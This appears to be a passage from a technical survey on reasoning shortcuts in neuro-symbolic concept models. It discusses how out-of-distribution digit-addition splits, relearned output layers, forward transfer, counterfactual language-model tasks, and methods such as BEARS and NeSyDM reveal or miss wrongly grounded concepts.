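Sums would expose all 19 of these shortcuts. The pair 0 + 1 exposes the ten that exchange 1 and 3, and 0 + 2 exposes the 18 that misread 2. The pair 1 + 3 exposes none. If the three pairs were equally common, a frozen model that misread only 2 would get two thirds of the sums right, and one that read only 0 correctly would get one third. These scores are predictions, because the experiment trained separate models for each row and did not test a frozen extractor on a new task.

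The bottom row shows how much a second task can help in training, but that task can then no longer serve as the test. Once a model has trained on products, any shortcut it still has must give the right products, by the same argument that made the original test set useless. High accuracy on products then shows only that training succeeded. Suppose the training data contained only the pair 4 and 6, labelled with both sum and product. A model that swapped the two digits would pass both tasks, and only a third task, such as subtraction, would expose it. A tester who trains on a second task therefore needs another one for the test, and should list the shortcuts that remain after the training tasks before choosing it.

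### What a relearned output layer hides

Engineers often reuse a network by keeping its extractor and training a new output layer on examples of the new task. This doesn't test whether the concepts are correctly grounded, because the new layer can learn to compensate for an extractor that gives concepts the wrong names.

A tester can train a new output layer on ambulance labels for the four equally common street scenes. The swapping extractor outputs "red light" for pedestrians, so the new layer learns to stop at "red light" and gets every scene right. Under fixed ambulance rules, the same extractor scores 50%. The merging extractor gives the same output for a pedestrian, a red light or both, so no layer can separate the lone red light from the other two scenes. The best possible score is 75%, from stopping for all three.

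Relearning the layer therefore tests whether the extractor keeps different things apart, but not whether it labels them correctly. In the even-digit example with t = 9, the extractor reads the four training pairs as (5, 1), (9, 1), (7, 3) and (9, 3). These are all different, so a new layer can memorise the correct product for each. The same holds for the other four shortcuts if the layer can distinguish the first digit from the second. A layer that ignores order would fail only with t = 6, where the extractor reads both 4 × 6 and 2 × 8 as a 4 and a 6.

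Training and testing the new layer on all 15 pairs of even digits would expose four of the shortcuts, because each gives two digits the same value. With t = 5, for example, the extractor reads both 4 and 6 as 5, so 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 look identical. The shortcut with t = 9, which models often learned, would still pass because it gives every even digit its own value.

Running both tests on the same extractor can help diagnose a fault. A model that scores well with a relearned layer but badly with fixed rules probably has distinct concepts with the wrong names. A model that scores badly on both may have merged concepts, or it may read the images poorly.

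### When the model learns its rules as well

Concept bottleneck models learn their output layer from the start, so their rules can be wrong too. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* calls the resulting fault a joint reasoning shortcut. The definition allows for the fact that nobody tells such a model which output should represent which concept. A model counts as correct if two conditions hold:

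- each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, apart from a reversible renaming of its values
- the learned rules undo any renaming or reordering before they compute the label.

A model that fits the training labels as well as possible but violates either condition has a joint reasoning shortcut. Its concepts, its rules, or both may be wrong. By this definition, a model whose extractor swaps concepts is correct if its output layer undoes the swap, although the same swap would be a shortcut if the concepts had fixed names from the start.

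In the paper's main example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Training covers every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model reduces each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtracts the second parity from the first and answers "odd" only if the result is 1.

| Digits | Parities | Difference | Model's answer | Correct answer |
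|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | even | even |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | even | even |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | odd | odd |
| even, odd (unseen) | 0, 1 | −1 | even | odd |

The failure in the last row comes from the learned rule. With the correct rule, the same concepts would give 0 + 1 = 1, which is odd, and the model would answer every pair correctly despite reading each digit as 0 or 1. So when a model has learned its own rules, a wrong label on new data does not show that its concepts are wrong. Correct concepts would not guarantee the right answer either, since the model could read every digit correctly and still apply the subtraction rule to the digits' parities.

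Learning the rules also creates far more shortcuts. For a small range of digits, the paper gives 64 shortcuts with fixed rules and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when the rules are learned too. The text describes the range as 0 to 4, but the figures fit four digits, 0 to 3. With four digits, a single network that reads each digit separately has 32 suitable maps. Letting it swap the two positions doubles this to 64, including the correct map. Counting the same way with learned rules gives 110,640 combinations of map and rule.

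The paper also proves when joint shortcuts are impossible. Besides the two usual assumptions about inputs and labels, it assumes that if two concept combinations lead to different labels, the output layer's prediction from a mixture of them is no more confident than its prediction from the better of the two alone. Under these conditions, if no definite map and rule form a joint shortcut, every model with the best possible training likelihood has correct concepts and rules in the sense just defined.

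Ordinary digit addition has no joint shortcuts, as required. On that task, the concept bottleneck model reached a concept F1 of 0.99 after the researchers matched its outputs to the true digits. Its learned rules scored 1.00 when given the true digits as input.

On the odd-or-even task, with no kind of pair left out, two models that learn an explicit table of rules scored at least 0.94 on labels but only 0.07 on concepts. Their concept collapse was 0.80, meaning they used only two of the ten digit values. A model that reduced each digit to its parity would have the same collapse. It would also have a concept F1 of 0.07, because each of its two values would match one true digit with a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1. When given the true digits, the two models' learned rules scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.

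The researchers then trained a concept bottleneck model without the even-odd pairs and used those pairs as the OOD test. They varied two kinds of annotation. Concept annotations taught the extractor the true digits, and rule annotations taught the output layer the correct label for the true digits.

| Annotations | Label F1, ordinary test | Label F1, OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
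| Rules only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The score of 0.01 is what we would expect from the subtraction rule, which gets every unseen pair wrong. The third row shows that a model can fail even when full annotations have taught it the concepts. The fourth row is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the sum of an even and an odd digit is always odd, so a program that always answered "odd" would score perfectly on the OOD test.

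The tester can isolate the concepts by replacing the learned layer with the correct rules. If the concepts had no names during training, the tester must first match them to the true concepts, which requires some annotated examples. The tester should skip this matching for named concepts, because it would hide the renaming that the test should expose.

### Forward transfer

Continual learning researchers use forward transfer to measure how well a model performs on a task it has not trained on. It is the model's accuracy on the next task in a sequence, before training on that task, minus the accuracy of an untrained network, averaged over all steps in the sequence. This resembles a frozen-extractor test, but the score depends on more than the quality of the model's concepts.

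The MNAdd-Seq benchmark of Marconato and colleagues shows the problem clearly because it has no shortcuts. It divides digit addition into nine tasks with two possible sums each, from 0 and 1 in the first task to 16 and 17 in the last. Every task contains a doubled digit, such as 4 + 4 in the task with sums 8 and 9, and the other pairs link all the other digits in the task to it. Yet the forward transfer of DeepProbLog models without concept annotations varied widely with the training method.

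| Training method | What it keeps from earlier tasks | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Restart for each task | nothing | 6.9 |
| Experience replay | images and labels | 8.2 |
| DER++ | images, labels and the old model's label outputs | 27.1 |
| DER | images and the old model's label outputs | 44.5 |
| COOL | images, labels and the old model's concept outputs | 83.2 |

The gap between DER and COOL largely reflects how well each preserves what the model has learned. DER's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points over ten runs, compared with 0.9 for COOL.

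However, forgetting does not fully explain the poor transfer, because a model that restarts for each task has nothing to forget and still transferred poorly. The amount of accuracy it later lost suggests that it got only about 70% of the sums right just after training on each task. Since it had not fully learned the current task, we can infer little from its low transfer about how it would have grounded the digits after successful training.

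The early tasks also introduce new digits. After the first task, the model has been trained on only 0 and 1, so only one of the seven pairs in the second task, 1 + 1, contains no new digit. If all pairs in a task are equally common, a model that classifies every familiar digit correctly, but never a new one, would average about 74% over the eight steps. COOL's published score is higher, even though the formula subtracts the accuracy of an untrained network. The published scores may have been calculated slightly differently, so they are safer for ranking methods than for judging any single method.

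Models with learned output layers do even worse. A concept bottleneck model trained with COOL and 10% concept annotations reached a final concept accuracy of 78.1%, not far below DeepProbLog's 84.5%, but its forward transfer was only 29.0. Marconato and colleagues attribute these models' weak label predictions mainly to forgetting in the output layer. Like the digit-addition splits, the benchmark is also unfair to these models, because each new task uses only sums that were absent from earlier training.

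A tester who uses forward transfer to test grounding should keep the addition rules fixed, include only digits the model has already seen, and report the model's accuracy on the current task alongside the transfer score.

### Proofs about learned concepts

Engineers can also reuse concepts in formal verification, where they try to prove that a property, such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road", holds for every input of a given kind. Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that wrong grounding undermines such proofs, because the proofs refer to pedestrians only through a learned concept.

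In the ambulance, the rules require a stop whenever the extractor outputs "pedestrian". A proof that the ambulance obeys this rule succeeds for any extractor. With the merging extractor, which never outputs "pedestrian", the proof holds only because the rule never applies. An engineer could notice this by checking whether the concept is ever active, but that check would miss the swapping extractor, which outputs "pedestrian" for red lights. A labelled image of a lone pedestrian exposes both extractors, so engineers should test on such images before they rely on the proof.

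## Does failing the split show bad grounding or only poor generalization?

A model that fails an OOD split may have learned the wrong concepts, or it may have learned the right ones and misread the test images because they were unlike anything in training. The score alone does not show which happened. The first problem needs better labels or rules, and the second needs more varied training images.

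The meaning of a test result depends on whether the test item distinguishes the suspected shortcut from correct grounding and whether its input is familiar. An input is familiar if training included the same combination of concepts in the same kind of images. The even-digit task, which trains on 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, has an example of each case.

| Test item | Example | If the model fails | If the model passes |
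|---|---|---|---|
| Separating, familiar input | 0 × 6 | Its concepts are probably wrong | It does not use this shortcut on familiar input |
| Separating, unfamiliar input | 4 + 4 | Wrong concepts or poor generalization | It does not use this shortcut here, and it coped with new input |
| Not separating, familiar input | New images of 4 + 6 | Training did not succeed | Nothing follows about the shortcut |
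| Not separating, unfamiliar input | 0 + 8 | Poor generalization, if it passes on familiar input | It coped with new input, but its concepts may be wrong |

Unfamiliar input can make a well-grounded model look like a badly grounded one. A driving model that learned correct concepts only from daytime footage may miss a pedestrian at night. Under the ambulance's rules, it then drives on, as the merging extractor would.

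Most items in the published digit-addition splits resemble 4 + 4, where a failure could mean either bad grounding or poor generalization. If the network processes each digit separately and the test images come from the same source as the training images, then each 4 is a familiar input and only the rules receive a new combination. A failure then points to wrong concepts or unsuccessful training. The ambiguity remains when the network processes the whole input at once or when the images have changed.

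### Six controls on the even-digit task

The next table gives the expected results for three idealised models that all answer the four training sums perfectly. One has correct grounding. Another has the shortcut with t = 9, which classifies 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. The third processes both digits together and classifies them correctly in the training pairs but poorly in new pairs.

| Measurement | Correct grounding | Shortcut with t = 9 | Correct on training pairs only |
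|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of the training pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Differences of the training pairs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Unseen sums 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 | 100% | 100% | low |
| The nine other unseen sums | 100% | 0% | low |
| Answer to 8 + 8 | 16 | 6 | varies |
| Concept accuracy, training pairs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy, unseen pairs | 100% | 0% | low |

The tester first trains a second model with the same architecture on the same pairs, adding the true digits as labels. If this concept-supervised model reads 99% of digits correctly, it should get about 98% of the unseen sums right, since both digits must be correct. If it gets only 60% right, the split is hard even for a model that was taught the concepts, so a similar score from the model trained only on sums isn't evidence of a shortcut. The annotations should cover only the training combinations, because annotating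 the unseen ones would remove the difficulty this control measures. The rules should stay fixed, since a model that learns its own rules can fail even when its concepts are fully annotated.

If the model trained with concept annotations passes the split, the architecture can solve it. The model trained only on task labels may still fail for reasons other than wrong concepts, because annotations also make training easier. The tester should therefore check that both models do about equally well on the ordinary test before comparing them on the split.

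The next control uses the true digits of each test item instead of images. The tester replaces the digits according to a known shortcut and passes the result through the rules, which gives the score of a model that has learned that shortcut perfectly. Of the 11 unseen pairs of even digits, each of the five shortcuts gives the correct sum for two, or 18%. The tester should also run the true digits through the rules unchanged. Any score below 100% means that the rules or the test labels contain a mistake.

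These predictions cover only the listed shortcuts. To check that the list is complete for a given kind of extractor, the tester can run the solver search of Takemura and colleagues, excluding the correct map and the listed shortcuts, and see whether it finds another shortcut. An observed score that matches none of the predictions suggests incomplete training, poor generalization or a different kind of extractor.

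A total that matches a shortcut's is still weak evidence of one, because a model that gets 18% of every kind of sum right has the same total. The tester should therefore compare accuracy on the separating pairs with accuracy on 0 + 8 and 2 + 6, which are just as new but which every shortcut answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 70% right on 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 but only 5% on the nine separating pairs. Unfamiliar combinations could explain the 30 points lost on the first group, but not the further 65 points lost on the separating pairs. Equal scores in both groups would point to poor generalization.

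The two groups should be alike in other respects. Neither 0 + 8 nor 2 + 6 contains a 4, so a model that is only bad at reading 4s would do worse on the separating pairs. Leaving out 0 + 4, 2 + 4 and 4 + 4 removes that difference. The groups also differ in their correct answers, and 4 + 4 is the best match for these because it sums to 8, as do 0 + 8 and 2 + 6. With 60 images per pair, a gap of less than about ten points between the two groups could be due to chance.

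Another control keeps the same images and changes only the rules, so no input is unfamiliar. The best new rule for this is to subtract the digits in each training pair, because a model that gets both the sum and the difference right must have both digits right. With t = 9, all four differences come out 10 too high. If a model gets 97% of the sums right but almost none of the differences on the same images, the images cannot be the cause of its failure.

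The old and new rules should be about equally sensitive to misreadings. Addition and subtraction are, because misreading one digit makes the answer wrong in both, but the driving rules are not. Suppose an extractor detects 90% of pedestrians and 90% of red lights, with independent errors. In scenes with both, the ordinary car stops 99% of the time because either detection is enough, but the ambulance stops only 90% of the time because it has to detect the pedestrian. Accuracy falls by nine points even though the extractor has learned no shortcut. Running a correctly grounded extractor with the same error rates through both sets of rules shows how large a fall to expect.

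The same approach would settle the doubt about SDD-OIA, whose OOD images may differ from the training images in more than their labels. The tester would score the ordinary and OOD test images under both the ordinary and the emergency rules. If the score under the ordinary rules is lower on the OOD images than on the ordinary ones, the difference measures the effect of the new scenes. If the score on the ordinary images drops under the emergency rules by more than misreadings predict, that suggests the concepts are wrongly grounded.

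The wrong answers can also help distinguish a shortcut from poor perception. A model with t = 9 answers 18 for 4 + 4 and 6 for 8 + 8, while one with t = 5 answers 10 and 14. Poor perception should scatter the errors more widely. Errors on 4 + 4 or 8 + 8 alone are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because handwritten 4s can look like 9s, and 8s can look like 3s. Errors on 0 + 0 and 6 + 6, where the t = 9 model answers 10 and 2, are stronger evidence because few people would mistake a 0 for a 5 or a 6 for a 1. If the model learned the shortcut, a single value of t should explain its errors on all nine separating pairs. To guard against a chance fit, the tester can choose t using half of the images and check it on the other half.

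If concept annotations exist for the test images, the tester can compare concept accuracy on seen and unseen combinations. Low accuracy on both indicates wrong concepts, provided the model gets the training sums right. High accuracy on seen combinations and low accuracy on unseen ones means that the model misreads new input. If concept accuracy is high on both but the predicted labels are still wrong, the rules or the test labels are at fault. The tester should compare accuracy digit by digit, because the two sets may contain different proportions of digits that the model often misreads. If a network reads each digit separately, its accuracy on a digit should not depend on the other digit in the pair, so a clear difference suggests that the images differ in some other way.

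### An extractor that reads the whole input

The hard case is the network in the last column of the table above, which is right on every combination it has seen and arbitrary on the rest. The training objective doesn't rule this out. A network that can output any two digits can read each of the 21 unseen ordered pairs of even digits in 100 ways, so 10⁴² concept maps agree with correct grounding on all four training pairs.

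This case can arise on standard data. Bortolotti and colleagues supply the two digits of MNAdd-EvenOdd as a single image, 56 pixels wide and 28 high, so the network reads them separately only if the model's code cuts the image in half. DeepProbLog usually assumes that the concepts are independent, so it multiplies one probability per digit, but each of those probabilities may still depend on the whole image.

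Definitions differ on whether such a network has failed at grounding. The 2023 definition by Marconato and colleagues requires the concepts to be right on every possible input, which makes this network a shortcut. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues also counts the network's concept map as a reasoning shortcut, but it wouldn't call the network a "shortcut predictor", because it reserves that term for models whose concepts are already wrong on the training distribution. The overview warns that guarantees from statistical learning theory, which bound concept errors on the training distribution, may not extend to unseen combinations.

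One argument for calling it failed grounding is that the concept "4" should depend only on the digit it names. If it means 4 beside a 6 but something else beside another 4, it also depends on the neighboring digit. Reusing it in a new task then carries the same risk as with t = 9. More training images of the same four pairs would not help.

The opposing view is that the failure shows only poor generalization. Shortcuts such as t = 9 arise because the sum does not determine the digits. If the training labels listed both digits instead of their sum, t = 9 would become impossible, but the network could still misread unseen pairs. Similarly, the overview notes that under concept supervision, a sufficiently expressive extractor can fit every annotated combination and still get the others wrong. On this view, the rules do not contribute to the failure, and calling it a shortcut would extend the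 term to almost any flexible classifier trained on an incomplete set of combinations.

The causal reading is more useful for choosing a repair. Another training task on the same four pairs would help against t = 9 but not against arbitrary readings of new pairs. Those call for more training combinations or a network that processes each object separately. The overview recommends separate processing where possible, but points out that a driving model would need to know where each object is. Annotated outlines are rarely available, and an object detector adds errors. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to reuse the concepts, because they are unreliable outside the training combinations either way.

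If the concept-supervised model also fails on unseen pairs after learning the seen ones, the architecture generalizes poorly even when its concepts are taught directly. The label-trained model may also have learned wrong concepts, so its own results still need checking.

Passing the split is harder to interpret too. A network that sees both digits and misreads a 4 only beside a 6 or an 8 would answer 4 + 4 correctly despite using a shortcut on the training data. Asking it for the differences of the training pairs would expose this. If the model gets those differences right but fails the unseen sums, it reads the digits correctly in familiar combinations but misreads them in new ones. The tester should ask for both the sum and the difference on unseen pairs too, because a network that swaps the two digits gets every sum right.

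### Tests of compositional generalization

Machine-learning researchers have long built splits from unseen combinations to test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new arrangements of known parts, rather than grounding. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) define such a split as one where the parts are equally frequent in training and testing and no combination occurs in both. Three well-known examples come close to this definition.

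CLEVR-CoGenT (Johnson et al., 2017) contains questions about rendered scenes. In training, cubes have one set of four colours, cylinders have another, and spheres can have any colour. In the test, the cubes and cylinders swap colour sets. SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018) requires a model to translate written commands into sequences of actions. In one split, "jump" appears in training only as a command by itself, and the model must then translate commands such as "jump twice". CFQ (Keysers et al., 2020) pairs questions with database queries. Its training and test sets contain elementary parts in similar proportions, but the combinations of those parts differ as much as possible.

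These tests resemble the unseen sums, but their labels reveal much more. A question in CLEVR-CoGenT may ask for the colour of a cube by name, so a model that confused "red" with "blue" would already fail in training. If it fails only when cubes and cylinders swap colours, the likely cause is poor generalization. In the even-digit task, a network that reads each digit separately has nothing new to generalize to, so the likely cause of failure is wrong concepts. Failure on the same kind of split can therefore point to either cause, depending on what the labels reveal and how much of the input the network sees at once.

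In CLEVR-CoGenT, a model could tell cubes from cylinders by colour and be right in every training scene, then call a red cube a cylinder in the test split. One can describe this error as a wrongly grounded concept of "cube" or as a failure to recognise cubes in new colours. SCAN's input is text, so vision errors can't occur, but the model has to learn the rules for combining words, and a failure may come from learning those rules wrongly.

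Shahid and Rothe tried to measure grounding and reasoning separately on visual logic puzzles. Their model, the Iterative Logic Tensor Network, revises its estimate of each cell step by step to better satisfy the rules, and learns from the correct solution at every step. The baseline is a Logic Tensor Network that predicts the whole solution in one step. Both models correctly read about 95% of the digits used in training. The researchers then tested them on three splits.

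| What was new in the test | Iterative model | One-step baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 62% (31 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 52% | 22% |
| Puzzles that need longer chains of deduction | 36% | 4% |

The split with new digits does not meet the researchers' definition, because it contains new parts as well as new combinations. It also shows how a model can pass with wrong concepts. Both models identified almost none of the new digits, yet the iterative model solved 31 puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that it represented the new digits as distinct, which is enough to apply the Sudoku rule that all digits in a row, column or block must differ. Renaming the digits consistently never breaks that rule, so the split cannot detect wrong names. Testing the new digits with arithmetic rules would reveal such errors.

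The other two splits are better evidence of a difference in reasoning, since the models read familiar digits about equally well. But at 95% accuracy per digit, misreading could still cause some of the failures that both models share. If a puzzle had 30 printed clues and the errors were independent, a model would read all of them correctly only 21% of the time. Solving each puzzle again with the true digits in place of the predicted ones would show how many failures came from misreading.

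In a related experiment from the study, another version of the iterative model received correct symbols instead of images. It scored 0.45 on satisfying the puzzle's constraints, while the full model scored 0.76. Because this version was trained separately, its lower score may reflect what it learned in training rather than how much correct symbols help. A cleaner comparison would give correct symbols to the trained full model.

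Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary for compositional generalization but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is plausible for models that learn to reason or reason approximately, but it does not apply to DeepProbLog with complete and exact rules, where correct concepts give the correct label for every combination. The evidence for this claim is also less direct than it sounds, because the baseline differs from the iterative model in both architecture and training target, and its "grounding" objective is to predict the finished puzzle. The claim that grounding is necessary conflicts with the 31 puzzles solved with misidentified digits, unless grounding means only telling the digits apart.

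### Counterfactual tasks for language models

A similar problem arises when tests of language models change the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compared 11 ordinary tasks with counterfactual versions, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. A model should do about equally well in both bases if it has learned a general method for addition, but worse in base 9 if it has largely memorised base-10 sums.

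A low score could also mean that the model had not understood the instruction. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the changed rule. For addition, they asked the model for the next whole number after a given one in the stated base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when it was not prompted to reason step by step.

| Base | Sums correct | Comprehension check |
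|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 usually passed a check of whether it understood base 9, but still got most of the sums wrong. Weaker models showed less evidence of understanding. GPT-3.5 passed only 56% of the checks for base 11 and got 3.8% of the sums right, so many of its errors may have come from misunderstanding the base.

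Like the concept-supervised model, the comprehension check rules out an innocent explanation for failure, in this case that the model did not understand the new rule. A language model has to understand the rule from a prompt, whereas in DeepProbLog the tester installs it directly. Passing the check does not show that the main task is as easy as before. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 requires an additional digit and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. These differences hardly explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 8 than in base 9, which the researchers attribute to how often each base appears in text.

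Failure also does not prove that a model lacks the ability. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 38.6% of the base-9 sums right. Sixteen worked examples raised this to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. All these models date from early 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging today's language models.

Some counterfactual items cannot detect a model that ignores the new rule. In base 9, 12 + 34 is 46, the same as in base 10, because nothing carries. But 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9 and 89 in base 10, so answering 89 would be a predicted error, like answering 6 for 8 + 8. A test of only sums without carries would miss this fault.

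Wu and colleagues' programming task allows a direct comparison of separating and non-separating items. They asked models to write programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The researchers found that the ordinary Python solution fails under the new numbering on 53 of the 164 problems. A model that ignores the change can still pass the other 111. They report scores for all 164 problems and for the 53, so readers can work out the scores for the other 111 by subtraction.

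| Model | Ordinary solution still works: old → new numbering | Ordinary solution fails: old → new numbering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.7% → 81.4% | 82.5% → 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% → 49.8% | 68.9% → 25.1% |
| Claude | 56.6% → 51.0% | 47.6% → 15.7% |
| PaLM-2 | 26.4% → 27.2% | 29.2% → 7.4% |

GPT-4 lost 8 points on the problems where ordinary Python would still have worked and 42 on those where it would not, so the unfamiliar instructions alone explain little of the larger loss. GPT-3.5 lost 26 points even on the first group, which suggests that the instructions themselves disrupted its programming. Its total loss therefore overstates how much it depended on the usual numbering. The two groups are not perfectly matched, since three of the four models already scored lower on the second group under the usual numbering.

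*Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested whether models follow the logic of a supposition or only react to cue words, for instance by preferring "cabbages" whenever "vegetarians" appears nearby. The control condition kept most of the text, including the supposition, but the next sentence referred to the real world, so the completion suggested by the cue word was no longer correct. Most models' preference for that completion fell only slightly, which suggests that they were mainly following the cue. GPT-3 was somewhat more sensitive to the change. Without the control condition, a model that reacted only to cue words could have scored well.

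## What have these splits shown about methods meant to prevent shortcuts?

Some methods for dealing with shortcuts are designed to teach the model the right concepts, for instance from a few annotated examples. Others are designed to make the model uncertain about exactly those concepts that the labels leave ambiguous. Marconato and colleagues call such a model shortcut-aware in their paper on the BEARS method. Accuracy on an OOD split is a fair measure of the first kind of method but a poor measure of shortcut-awareness.

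### What a shortcut-aware model should answer

The MNAdd-Half training set contains the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the model can output only the digits 0 to 4, it has two shortcuts. One maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the other maps them to 4, 1 and 2. The training labels fit the correct map and both shortcuts equally well, so a shortcut-aware model should give each of the three maps a third of its probability.

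| Pair | Correct grounding | 2, 3, 4 read as 3, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 read as 4, 1, 2 | Shortcut-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 (seen) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, certain |
| 1 + 1 (unseen) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, certain |
| 3 + 4 (unseen) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7, 5 or 3, a third each |

On 3 + 4, a separating item, the user can tell from the even spread not to rely on the answer. Accuracy barely reflects this benefit. Suppose the model gives the first shortcut 34% and the other two maps 33% each. Its top answer is then wrong on 17 of the 18 unseen pairs, so it scores 5.6%, the same as a model that is certain of that shortcut.

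Expected calibration error (ECE) does distinguish the two. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|,

where |B| is the number of predictions in bin B and n is the total. On the unseen pairs, the certain model has an ECE of 0.94 and the hesitant one about 0.32. Researchers compute ECE for labels and, if they have concept annotations, for concepts too. A low value is not sufficient. A model that was 39% confident about every digit and got 39% of them right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not tell anyone which digits to trust.

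Most neuro-symbolic models cannot express this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent given the image. For 2 + 3, the model should assign a probability of one third to each of (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). If it drew each digit independently, with the same probabilities for each digit, it would also produce pairs such as (2, 1) and would give the correct sum only a third of the time. The overview by Marconato and colleagues cites a proof that the independence assumption prevents shortcut-awareness under most rules.

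### BEARS: an ensemble that disagrees

BEARS, from 2024, gets around the problem with several extractors, usually five, and averages their predictions. It trains them one after another. Extractor number t maximises

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x)),

where p̄ is the average of the extractors so far, including the new one. The first term rewards correct labels, the KL term rewards concepts that differ from the average, and the entropy H rewards uncertainty. Ideally, each extractor learns a different shortcut, so they disagree only about ambiguous concepts. The method needs no concept annotations.

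On the unseen pairs of MNAdd-Half, BEARS cut DeepProbLog's label ECE from 0.92 to 0.39 and its concept ECE from 0.87 to 0.38. An ordinary ensemble, whose members had no incentive to disagree about concepts, lowered the concept ECE only to 0.77. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated the same runs in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* and found that OOD label accuracy hardly changed, from 5.8% without BEARS to 6.3% with it. These results resemble those of the hesitant model above.

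BEARS improved label calibration less for a model trained with the semantic loss, lowering its OOD label ECE only from 0.95 to 0.75. That model has a learned output layer, and only three of the 18 unseen pairs have a sum that occurred in training, so it can be confidently wrong about a label even when its concept predictions are suitably uncertain.

The uncertainty can also guide annotation. On a Kandinsky task, Marconato and colleagues requested annotations for the objects about which the model was least certain. With BEARS, DeepProbLog exceeded 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests. DeepProbLog reached about 75% when objects were chosen using its own uncertainty or at random.

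### Diffusion models: concepts filled in one at a time

NeSyDM, the method of van Krieken and colleagues, uses a single extractor. It starts with every concept masked and fills in the values step by step, using those it has already filled in, so the second digit can depend on the first. The training loss rewards recovering masked concepts, recovering the label and keeping the concepts uncertain. The "conditional" version encourages uncertainty only among concept values that fit the label, while the "unconditional" version encourages it among all values. To answer a question, the model draws 1,000 samples, applies the rules to each and takes the most common label.

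The table gives percentages, including ECE, for two digit splits. BEARS here uses DeepProbLog extractors.

| Split | Model | Labels | Concepts | OOD labels | OOD concepts | OOD concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 39.0 | 86.7 |
| MNAdd-Half | BEARS | 99.2 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 39.5 | 37.9 |
| MNAdd-Half | NeSyDM, unconditional | 99.1 | 79.4 | 10.9 | 57.2 | 32.8 |
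| MNAdd-Half | NeSyDM, conditional | 99.1 | 71.2 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 11.2 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 85.4 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | BEARS | 92.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | NeSyDM, unconditional | 97.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 19.1 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | NeSyDM, conditional | 98.3 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The two values of 11.2 have the same standard deviation as well, so at least one is probably a copying error.

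On MNAdd-Half, NeSyDM, the conditional model, has much better concepts than DeepProbLog, but its scores suggest that it represents its uncertainty about the digits well, not that it has identified them correctly. It predicts each digit from that digit's image and the value it has already assigned to the other digit. Suppose it has assigned 3 to the other digit and the current image shows a 2. If the other image is a 3, it must predict 2 to reach the sum of 5. If the other image is a 4, it must predict 3 to reach 6. Its inputs are the same in both cases, so it cannot combine correct grounding with the shortcut that reads 4 as 3.

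NeSyDM can combine correct grounding with the other shortcut. An even mixture of the two, with ties broken at random, would classify every 0 and 1 correctly and half of the other digits. Its concept accuracy on the ordinary test would be 71.4%, close to NeSyDM's published 71.2%. On the unseen pairs, the same mixture would score 69.4%, but NeSyDM scores 61.8%. The gap may come from unfamiliar inputs, since training never included a 2 beside a digit that the network classified as 0.

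MNAdd-EvenOdd is harder to interpret because shortcuts alone cannot explain NeSyDM's failure. Even the worst-scoring shortcuts get 9.5% of the unseen pairs right on this split, while NeSyDM gets almost none. In training, an 8 appears only beside a 2 or a 4, so the network can learn to choose whatever value brings the sum to 10 or 12. If it does the same when an 8 appears beside a 0, it will miss the correct answer, 8. The dependence between digits that lets NeSyDM express uncertainty appropriately would then also make it generalize poorly.

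On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's concept accuracy rises from 0.4% on familiar digit pairs to 7.5% on unseen ones. If the model processed each digit separately, the change in digit frequencies could raise its accuracy to at most 0.7%, so one digit seems to influence how the model reads the other. van Krieken and colleagues describe the baselines as reading the digits separately, but the layer list in the BEARS paper shows an encoder that takes both digits as one image. The out-of-distribution scores on this task therefore reflect both bad grounding and poor generalization.

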